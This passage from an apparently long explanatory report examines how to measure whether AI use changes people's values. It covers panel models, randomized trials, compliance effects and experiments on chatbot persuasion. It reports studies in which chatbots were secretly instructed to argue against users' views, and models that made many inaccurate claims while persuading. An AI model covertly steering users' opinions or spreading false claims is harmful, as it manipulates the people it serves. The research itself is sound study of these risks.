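Once researchers have dealt with these problems, they still need to know whether a change lasts. Kiley and Vaisey compare two models of how people arrive at their answers. In the active-updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adds whatever has influenced her since:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is her answer in survey t and vₜ is the new influence. Any change stays until something else moves her. In the settled-dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency U, formed before the study began:

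yₜ = U + vₜ

A drought or a bad week can still affect an answer, but the next time she starts from U again.

Two surveys can't separate the models, because both allow someone to go from 4.0 to 5.0. They differ about the third survey. If she updates, the best guess is her latest answer, 5.0. If she is settled, her two earlier answers are equally good clues to U, and the best guess is their average, 4.5. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

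expected y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

φ is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. It is 0.5 if people's views are settled and approaches 1 if they update them. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and α is a constant.

They estimated φ for 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. The data came from groups who answered three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions, and φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the 183.

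One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all 257 had settled views, about half, or 129, should have given the second answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That figure is probably too low, because some people with lasting changes are already among the 129. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer, and half of the others did, then about 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, had lasting changes.

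Kiley and Vaisey found that fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% did on any question. Even doubled, these rates are low for a two-year interval. One exception was confidence in the executive branch, which showed strong updating in the group surveyed from 2008 to 2012. But the president had changed after their first survey, so they were judging a different government. Another exception was gay marriage, where many individuals lastingly changed their views while political leaders were changing their own positions. Support for legal marijuana was also growing at the time, but mainly because younger people were replacing older ones.

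The method misses any influence that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs it and φ stays the same. A shared AI could have this kind of influence. Random error also pulls φ towards 0.5, which makes people look more settled than they are.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same 183 questions with a method that fits all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and group. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with the rest undecided. The updating model fitted better in every group for only three questions, none of which concerns a value or an attitude: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going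 to a bar. The new method also covers part of the blind spot. A model with no lasting change in individuals or group averages fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably.

Four years may be too short to see slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. It found strong support for the idea that people keep changing in lasting ways over their lives. However, these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

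Kiley later took up the disagreement in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which argues that researchers had asked whether people change when they should have asked how much. It proposes setting aside random fluctuation and measuring what share of the remaining differences in people's answers comes from individuals changing over time. In the later version, which covers 610 items from seven surveys, change within individuals was common but did not account for a large share of those differences. This fits both sets of findings, since two neighbours can each drift a little every year and still be about as far apart after a decade as when they started.

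Even large life events may do little to political views. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, followed people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom through six transitions, including first parenthood, unemployment and retirement. None had a substantive effect across 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences. The one-point rise in the value Elena placed on security after losing her job would be surprising by this standard, although the study did not measure values such as security.

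Values in Schwartz's sense seem to follow a similar pattern of large fluctuations and slow lasting change. In the Dutch panel, the correlation was 0.53 from one survey to the next and 0.44 between the first and the last, twelve years apart. If values had changed only through active updating, with no random error, the correlation between the first and last surveys would be the product of the six correlations between neighbouring surveys, or about 0.02. Most of the movement between neighbouring surveys must therefore have been noise or temporary change.

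### What crises and ageing do to values

Crises can move values quickly. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a study of Finnish adolescents whose security scores rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and soon returned to their earlier level. In Poland, security scores rose during the pandemic, but the rise was no longer statistically significant four weeks into the lockdown. Scores for tolerance and conformity to rules were still higher than before the pandemic, and hedonism scores were still lower.

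Some shifts last longer. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) used data on Australians from three years before the pandemic, from April 2020 (2,321 people) and from the end of that year. All four broad groups of values were stable before the pandemic. Conservation values then became more important and openness to change became less important, though the change in openness had reversed by late 2020. Without the pre-pandemic measurements, the researchers could not have ruled out that both changes were long-term trends.

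Ageing changes values more slowly. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed peace activists for 18 years and a representative sample of Germans for 26. All four groups of values changed up to about age 40. Conservation and self-transcendence became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important.

In the Dutch panel, the centred security scores of the youngest members, aged 16 to 28 at the start, rose by about 0.03 points a year. The scores of the two middle generations changed about half as fast, and those of the oldest hardly changed. Over two years, the change for the youngest comes to 0.06 points, or about an eighth of the standard deviation of people's underlying security levels. If most of the assistant's users are in their twenties, part of any rise in their security scores is normal for their age.

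### How large and how lasting a shift must be

No universal threshold exists, but the valley can work out a rough one. With an SD of 0.8 and r = 0.6, the typical change in one resident's score between two surveys is

0.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 0.72 points.

About 95% of residents would therefore move by less than 1.4 points in either direction even if the town's average stayed the same. Ana's rise of 1.0 is within this range. If these were real survey answers, we could not tell from two scores whether her values had changed, let alone why. Averaging several surveys from before and several from after would help, because temporary influences would partly cancel out.

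A group's average is far steadier than one person's score. If 400 residents answer both surveys, their average will typically move by about 0.04 points (0.72/√400) by chance, and 95% of the time by no more than 0.07. Ageing at the Dutch rate would add at most about 0.08 points in two years, even if all 400 were young adults. Chance and ageing together would therefore not usually produce a change of more than about 0.15 points, or roughly 0.2 SD. The town's rise of 0.5 is well above this, and more than four times the initial rise in security during the Polish lockdown. If the wording was the same and the same people answered both times, the rise needs another explanation.

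Whether the shift will last is a separate question, which takes at least a third survey to answer. If the town's average falls back to 4.1 once the rains return, most of the change was a reaction to the drought, to the assistant's talk about it, or to both. A follow-up after a few weeks would be too early, since the rise in conservation values in Australia lasted for months. A follow-up during the same drought would not be enough either, because values can stay high while the pressure continues. For principals who revise their weights every two years, even a temporary peak matters if it falls on the day of the survey, because it would count until the next revision.

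A shift below the threshold can still be real. The assistant added only 0.1 points to the town's average. If it had been the only influence, a before-and-after survey of 400 people could not have distinguished its effect from ordinary drift. A large enough randomized trial could, because ageing and drought would affect both groups alike.

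## Assigning AI exposure at random

Ana and Ben opened the assistant because they already worried about water, and that worry distorted every comparison between them and their neighbours. If a lottery instead decided who got the assistant, the draw would have no connection with worry, age or anything else about a resident.

With two places for the four residents, there are six possible draws, all equally likely. The table uses each resident's potential outcomes from earlier to show what a researcher would find after each draw.

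| Who gets the assistant | Their average | Average of the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Ana and Carla | 4.9 | 4.3 | +0.6 |
| Ana and Dev | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Ben and Carla | 4.6 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Ben and Dev | 4.3 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| Carla and Dev | 4.2 | 4.8 | −0.6 |

The six differences average 0.2, which is the true effect. The lottery produces the misleading top row one time in six, but residents who choose for themselves produce it every time.

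A researcher gets only one draw, and with four people that draw will often leave the groups unbalanced. A large imbalance is much less likely with larger groups. If 1,000 of 2,000 residents are worriers and the lottery splits the town in half, each half will usually contain between 480 and 520 of them. Random assignment tends to balance every other confounder too, including those that nobody has thought of or could measure. The drought affects both halves alike. The confidence interval allows for the chance imbalance that remains.

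### What researchers can randomize

The most direct option is to randomize access, either by giving an AI to some people and not to others or by taking it away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. Zhao and colleagues expect researchers to need this design more often as people who don't use AI become rare.

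The lottery only makes the groups similar before the draw. In that experiment, 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The 14-day group could earn $80 for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. If lonely people were more likely to leave one group than the other, the two would no longer be comparable. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after weighting the answers for dropout, but weighting can only correct for differences they measured. They also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

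When researchers can't control access, they can randomize encouragement, for example by inviting some residents to try the assistant. They can also vary how much people use an AI or how it behaves. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, gave the comparison group in their chatbot experiment a fixed text written by AI, so they measured the effect of conversing with an AI, not of reading its advice.

A lottery among individuals misses spillover, but researchers can measure it by randomizing in two stages. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial of a medical chatbot with 179 physicians. The trial randomly selected 117 of them, then randomly chose which of their patients got the chatbot. None of the other 62 physicians' patients had access. If patients without the chatbot differed between the two groups of physicians, that would show an effect that reached them through their physician.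 Researchers could do the same in the valley by randomly selecting streets, then households within them.

### Being assigned and being reached

Suppose the town sends invitations to 1,000 residents chosen at random and none to another 1,000. Of the invited residents, 70% use the assistant, compared with 20% of the others, who find it on their own. A year later, security scores average 4.50 in the invited group and 4.40 in the other.

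The difference of 0.10 is the effect of assignment, also called the intention-to-treat effect. It compares the groups as the lottery formed them, so the invited group includes the 30% who ignored the invitation. Leaving those people out would bring back the confounder, because people who accept an invitation to discuss water are likely to be worriers.

The effect of assignment answers the town's question if it wants to know what sending invitations does. To learn what the assistant does to people who use it, we can divide the residents by how they would respond. About 20% would use the assistant with or without an invitation, and 30% would not use it in either case. That leaves 50% who use it only if invited. The invitation changes nothing for the other half, so this half must account for the whole difference:

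0.10 = 0.5 × effect on those who use it only if invited

The effect on them is 0.20 points. This is the effect among those reached, or complier average causal effect. In general,

effect among those reached = effect of assignment ÷ (share exposed in the assigned group − share exposed in the control group).

The division relies on two assumptions. One, the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects people's answers only through the exposure. If the invitation itself mentions the drought and raises every recipient's score by 0.02, the groups will differ by 0.12 and the division will give 0.24 instead of 0.20. The other, monotonicity, is that assignment never prevents an exposure that would otherwise have happened. It would fail if a few residents avoided whatever the town hall recommends.

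Even when both assumptions hold, the 0.20 applies only to residents whose use depended on the invitation. Someone like Ana, who would have used the assistant anyway, contributes nothing to the estimate, and the effect on her could be larger or smaller.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used both measures in a trial with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had the usual commercial features, such as web search and voice. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it through tasks such as planning a trip. They could also import a summary of their preferences from an AI they already used. Their average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point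 scale.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups for the next eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). It was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fit naturally. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also did, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. People in every group earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

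To make the groups less likely to differ by chance, Velez and colleagues sorted the participants into 158 blocks of 20 people with similar views on basic income and similar use of the platform, then randomly assigned people to groups within each block. They compared the groups on 20 characteristics, and only one, how often people had used AI before the study, differed by more than chance would usually produce. Random assignment should produce about one such difference in 20 comparisons, and adjusting for prior AI use moved the main estimate only from 0.034 to 0.035 SD.

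The outcome was the average of the answers to three questions, about basic income in general, a payment of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. The chatbot argued against basic income with people who supported it and for it with people who opposed it, so shifts in the two groups would partly cancel out in a simple average. The researchers therefore counted any shift towards the chatbot's side as positive.

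Being assigned to hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on the five-point scale. In a hypothetical vote on the $1,500 payment, it would have shifted about 1 percentage point of the votes, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

This small effect is an average over everyone the chatbot was supposed to persuade, including people it had no chance to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had come across the topic. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had reached 60% of the hidden-persuasion group at least once.

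Velez and colleagues counted people as reached if the chatbot had argued its assigned side with them at least once. They didn't count mentions alone because a mention is not always an argument, and the chatbot's remarks against basic income often conceded its benefits first. Among those who completed the final survey, assignment raised the share reached by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51, rather than by the 0.60 based on mentions, gives an effect among those reached of about 0.068 SD after accounting for rounding (interval 0 to 0.136).

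Monotonicity is easy to accept here, since an instruction to argue for a position would rarely stop the chatbot from doing so. The exclusion restriction is less certain, because people who saw only a hedged mention count as unreached, even though the mention may have shifted their views slightly in either direction.

The single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD (interval 0.31 to 0.41) and the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. The low reach of hidden persuasion explains only a small part of the gap between the two effects, because even among the people it reached, its effect was less than a fifth as large. Exposure was also much weaker with hidden persuasion. The sentences naming basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

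Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the 0.36 effect immediately after the conversation, whereas a hidden argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect of hidden persuasion was 0.099 SD. These people were not selected at random, so this result is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted.

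Their pilot on the same platform suggests that such effects fade. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD while it was running. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

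The main trial showed no sign that the effect of hidden persuasion builds up. Weekly surveys that asked one of the three questions found differences between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their answers shifted no more. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 SD, the effect would reach 0.44 SD after two years, which is large. The weekly results don't support that projection, but each had a margin of error of almost 0.04 SD, so they can't rule out slow growth.

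Compared with the group that had neither kind of persuasion, users agreed more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it (by 0.11 SD each). However, they did not report less trust in it, and they sent about as many messages.

Velez and colleagues list reasons why the 0.034 estimate could be too high or too low as a guide to what a company could achieve. It could be too high because few people have firm views on basic income, and because the payments and added platform features created openings for persuasion that ordinary use would not. It could be too low because the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or give them biased sources. Participants had also known the chatbot for only four weeks, and the consent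 form had warned them that they might see persuasive content. The study measured people's attitude to one policy rather than a value.

### What the control group was doing

All three groups in that trial talked to the same two models and saw the same economics stories, so comparing the groups cannot detect any influence these had on everyone. The 0.034 SD is the effect of a hidden instruction relative to an ordinary chatbot, so it is not evidence that ordinary chatbots have no effect on people's views.

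The same limit affects a four-week trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Across the nine combinations, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues point out that without a group that used no chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The trial can estimate the effect of voice compared with text, or of one kind of topic compared with another.

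Voice users were less lonely at the end of the trial than text users, but the researchers calculated this while holding daily minutes of use constant, and random assignment had affected the minutes. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice, so six minutes a day was typical for a voice user but suggested unusual keenness in a text user. Matching people on minutes therefore compares different kinds of people and can bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed. Longer daily use was also associated with greater loneliness, but participants chose how long to use the AI, so this is only a correlation.

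*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same 981 people. Their preferences about whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Such a preference is closer to a value than loneliness is, though it still concerns one particular choice.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of the same model every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to eager to befriend the user. The researchers created them using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it.

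Users of the warmer versions felt more distress at parting from the AI than users of the colder ones, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points, and saw the AI more as a friend and less as a tool, by 14 points. Their emotional and social health did not measurably differ. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm model and lower with the warmest. A trial that compared only the coldest and warmest models would have missed this peak, which is a good reason to randomize several levels of a trait.

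Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the topic of conversation. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier, those who discussed emotions were no worse off and those who discussed politics were better off. The people who discussed emotions may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The comparison between studies is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

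*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) did include people who were not assigned to talk to a chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 French participants. Half were assigned to have a personal conversation with an AI tool of their choice every day for 28 days, and the rest carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone.

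The control group continued its usual AI use, according to the trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). The trial therefore estimates the effect of adding daily personal conversations with AI to whatever chatbot use was already part of ordinary life in France in early 2026. The participants also had to reflect on their feelings and problems every day. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues consider that such conversations might encourage people to brood. If so, a daily diary might have a similar effect, and researchers would need a comparison group that kept one to tell how much the AI itself contributed.

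| Trial | What chance decided | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Whether the chatbot had a hidden instruction to persuade | The same chatbot without the instruction |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and the kind of topic | ChatGPT in another mode or on another topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | How warm the AI was, the topic, and whether it remembered earlier chats | A colder, differently used or forgetful version |
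| Fréget and colleagues | A request for daily personal conversations | Life as usual, including usual AI use |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI assistants | Regular use after one day off |

Adding personal conversations with an AI to ordinary life made people lonelier, and taking AI away from regular users made them less lonely. Making the AI warmer had no measurable effect on social health. One possible explanation for all three findings is that talking to an AI takes time away from other people, however friendly the AI is. The MIT and OpenAI trial can't test this explanation because all its participants used a chatbot.

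The last four trials in the table mainly studied well-being, social life and attachment to AI, with some questions about people's beliefs and preferences about AI. None was designed to measure value priorities. Someone can become lonelier without valuing security or achievement any more or less, so effects on these outcomes can't be treated as effects on values.

### What a year-long trial on values would need

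To find out how ordinary AI use affects values, researchers would need a full values questionnaire, a comparison group that uses AI much less, and enough time for lasting changes to appear. They would survey people several times before random assignment, during the year, and some months after it ends. The biggest practical obstacle is the number of people the study would need.

Suppose the aim is to detect an effect of assignment of 0.03 SD, about the size that Velez and colleagues found for an attitude. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by √(2/n) SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as this. For an effect of d, that gives

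n = 2 × 2.8² / d²

With d = 0.03, n is 15.68 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people in each group. The same formula reproduces the detectable effect given in Fréget and colleagues' plan. They planned for 4,000 people to finish in each group, which would let them detect an effect of 2.8 × √(2/4,000) ≈ 0.06 SD.

Surveying participants before the experiment reduces the number needed. If first and final scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first score removes a share r² of the variation between people in final scores. In the Dutch panel described earlier, r averaged 0.53 for values, so adjusting for one earlier survey would remove 28% of the variation. Adjusting for the average of six earlier surveys would remove about 46%, assuming that every pair of surveys is equally correlated.

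| Surveys before the draw | People who must finish | People to recruit if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34,800 | 43,600 |
| One | 25,100 | 31,300 |
| Six, averaged | 18,800 | 23,400 |

Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of attitudes to basic income, which helped them roughly halve the uncertainty a simple comparison would have given. Their standard error was 0.018 SD, so they could reliably detect effects of about 0.05 SD or larger. The effect they found, 0.034 SD, was below that limit.

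Low compliance would be much more expensive than dropout. If the AI changes values by 0.03 SD in people whose use is altered, but assignment alters the use of only half the participants, the average effect of assignment falls to 0.015 SD. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or about 139,000 without earlier surveys. Over a year, many in the low-use group would go back to AI for work or school. Paying them the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered would cost $2,080 per person, or about $26 million for the 12,500 people needed in one group with one earlier survey. Many people who accept that payment for two weeks would probably refuse it for a year.

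If researchers test ten values separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%. They could instead choose one value in advance, or apply a stricter standard to all ten, which would require about 70% more people. To include spillover from AI users to the people around them, researchers would have to randomize whole towns, which would require even more people because neighbours tend to resemble one another.

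Randomizing the AI's behaviour would be far easier, since nobody has to give anything up. A company could assign two versions of its chatbot to hundreds of thousands of users and survey their values a year later. But this would show only the effect of the difference between the versions.

A trial in the valley could be much smaller. In the four-resident example, the assistant's average effect was 0.2 points, or 0.25 SD, and the formula gives about 250 people per group for an effect of that size. But the town would have had to hold the lottery before it introduced the assistant. Taking the assistant away from some users now would show only the effect of stopping, and the experiment on X suggests that stopping may not undo the effects of two years of use.

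## How far one persuasive conversation moves people

A year-long trial on values would be expensive, but researchers have already run many short experiments on persuasion. A participant rates an opinion, talks for a few minutes to a chatbot instructed to change it, and rates the opinion again. These experiments measure beliefs, attitudes and actions. The results may also be evidence about values, depending on what changed in the participants' minds.

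In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared the standard conversation with several variants to find out why. Telling the AI to keep its replies short roughly halved their length but did not detectably weaken the effect, and belief still fell by 13.8 points (0.65 SD). The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. The 13.8 points are a before-and-after change, so regression to the mean may account for some of the drop. But it would have lowered scores in the weaker variant too, so it can't explain the difference between the two.

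### Arguing over 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, three studies of 76,977 UK adults in total, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, one of 19 language models then argued for a stance chosen in advance. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

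A conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on average across the conditions tested. This average includes people who agreed with the model from the start and had little room to move. Among those who initially disagreed, the average was 15.2 points.

Reading a short text produces much of the same effect as a conversation. A 200-word text written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved them by 10.5. The conversation therefore added 3.6 points, about a third of its total effect. An earlier paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the contrast to the smaller scale of earlier studies, which is plausible because a 3.6-point difference is easy to miss in a small sample.

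The title's "levers" are what a developer or campaigner could change to make a model more persuasive. One was size, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training after a model has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. If the valley's assistant had a similar update between the two surveys, its influence could have changed by more than a third even though its name stayed the same.

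The researchers also used post-training to try to make the models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade the participant most, and the chatbot sent that reply. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Giving the models information about the participant added 0.4 points, which is surprisingly little given how much people worry about personalised propaganda.

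Each model received one of eight instructions, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of moral values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which relies on a personal and non-judgemental exchange. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of such claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions.

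More claims also meant more false ones. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Perhaps models that have to produce many claims run out of true ones. The false claims do not seem to be why the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it persuaded no better.

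Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move the average participant by 15.9 points and a participant who initially disagreed by 26.1. About 30% of the claims the model made would be inaccurate. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2025, so current models could exceed these estimates.

When the researchers contacted participants again a month after the first study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The decline probably continues after that. In the pilot that Velez and colleagues ran for their eight-week trial, less than a fifth of the effect was left after nine weeks.

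### Voters and candidates

People know far more about presidential candidates than about most of the 707 issues, and their views of candidates are harder to change. A few months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). This raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was at least 10 points.

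Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, and repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The right-hand column shows how many percentage points more likely people were to choose the candidate their chatbot supported.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in vote intention |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
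| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland (first round) | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland (first round) | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure compares people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so it combines the effects of both chatbots. After talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, Canadians were 5.0 points more likely to choose Carney than before. The 8.4-point figure is therefore larger than that chatbot's effect compared with no chatbot.

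Facts again mattered in Canada, where people shifted 2.5 points over the conversation, rather than 7.2, when the pro-Poilievre chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, the same restriction had no detectable effect on vote intentions.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect had persisted. That figure is less solid than it sounds because it is inferred from a regression. The regression uses each person's change during the conversation to predict their change between the first answer and the follow-up, holding the first answer constant. The slope was 0.34, which Lin and colleagues read as 34% of the effect persisting. They prefer this method because a plain comparison of the two groups is unlikely to detect an effect that has already shrunk, and they support it with simulations.

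In those simulations, however, every change during the conversation is an effect of the chatbot. Real answers also fluctuate for no particular reason. Suppose the chatbot persuaded nobody, and everyone's three answers varied independently around a fixed opinion, with a correlation of r between any two. The regression would still find a slope of

r / (1 + r)

With r = 0.6 that is 0.375, even though there was no effect to persist. The first two answers were only about eight minutes apart, so random fluctuation may have been small compared with real persuasion. If so, the distortion would also be small, but we can't tell from the slope alone.

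Comparing the groups as randomly assigned avoids the problem. In that comparison, the remaining effect on candidate preference was 26% of the original, which Lin and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.5). The corresponding figure for Trump was 0.0. Some of the effect therefore probably lasted, but "a third" is a rough guess.

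### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI could get people to sign real petitions, since people can easily say they support a cause without acting on it. The petitions covered subjects ranging from child poverty to the voting system. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. In the treatment group, a model tried to persuade the participant to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and submitted a name and an email address.

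The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. These are small actions, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen with vaccination or dieting.

The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second, though with so few conditions, a fairly strong relationship could go unnoticed. Two other results are stronger evidence of this. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for collecting signatures.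 Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

Much of the effect on behaviour came from getting people to act on views they already held, so a change in behaviour may not reflect a change in values. If more townspeople sign a petition for a fuller reservoir after talking to the assistant, they may value security no more than they did before.

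The table puts the main results together. The sizes in different rows are not directly comparable, because both the scales and the baselines differ.

| Outcome | Experiments | Baseline | Immediate effect | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual belief (conspiracy theories) | *Just the Facts* | The same people before the conversation | 13.8 points (0.65 SD) with short replies | Lasting, according to Costello and colleagues' 2024 paper |
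| Policy attitude | Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Vote intention | Lin and colleagues | A chatbot for the rival candidate | 2–3 percentage points in the US, 6–10 in Canada and Poland | Perhaps a quarter to a third after a month in the US, with much uncertainty |
| Action | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | A conversation on a neutral topic | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signatures | One-off action, recorded straight after the conversation |

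### Would a human have done the same?

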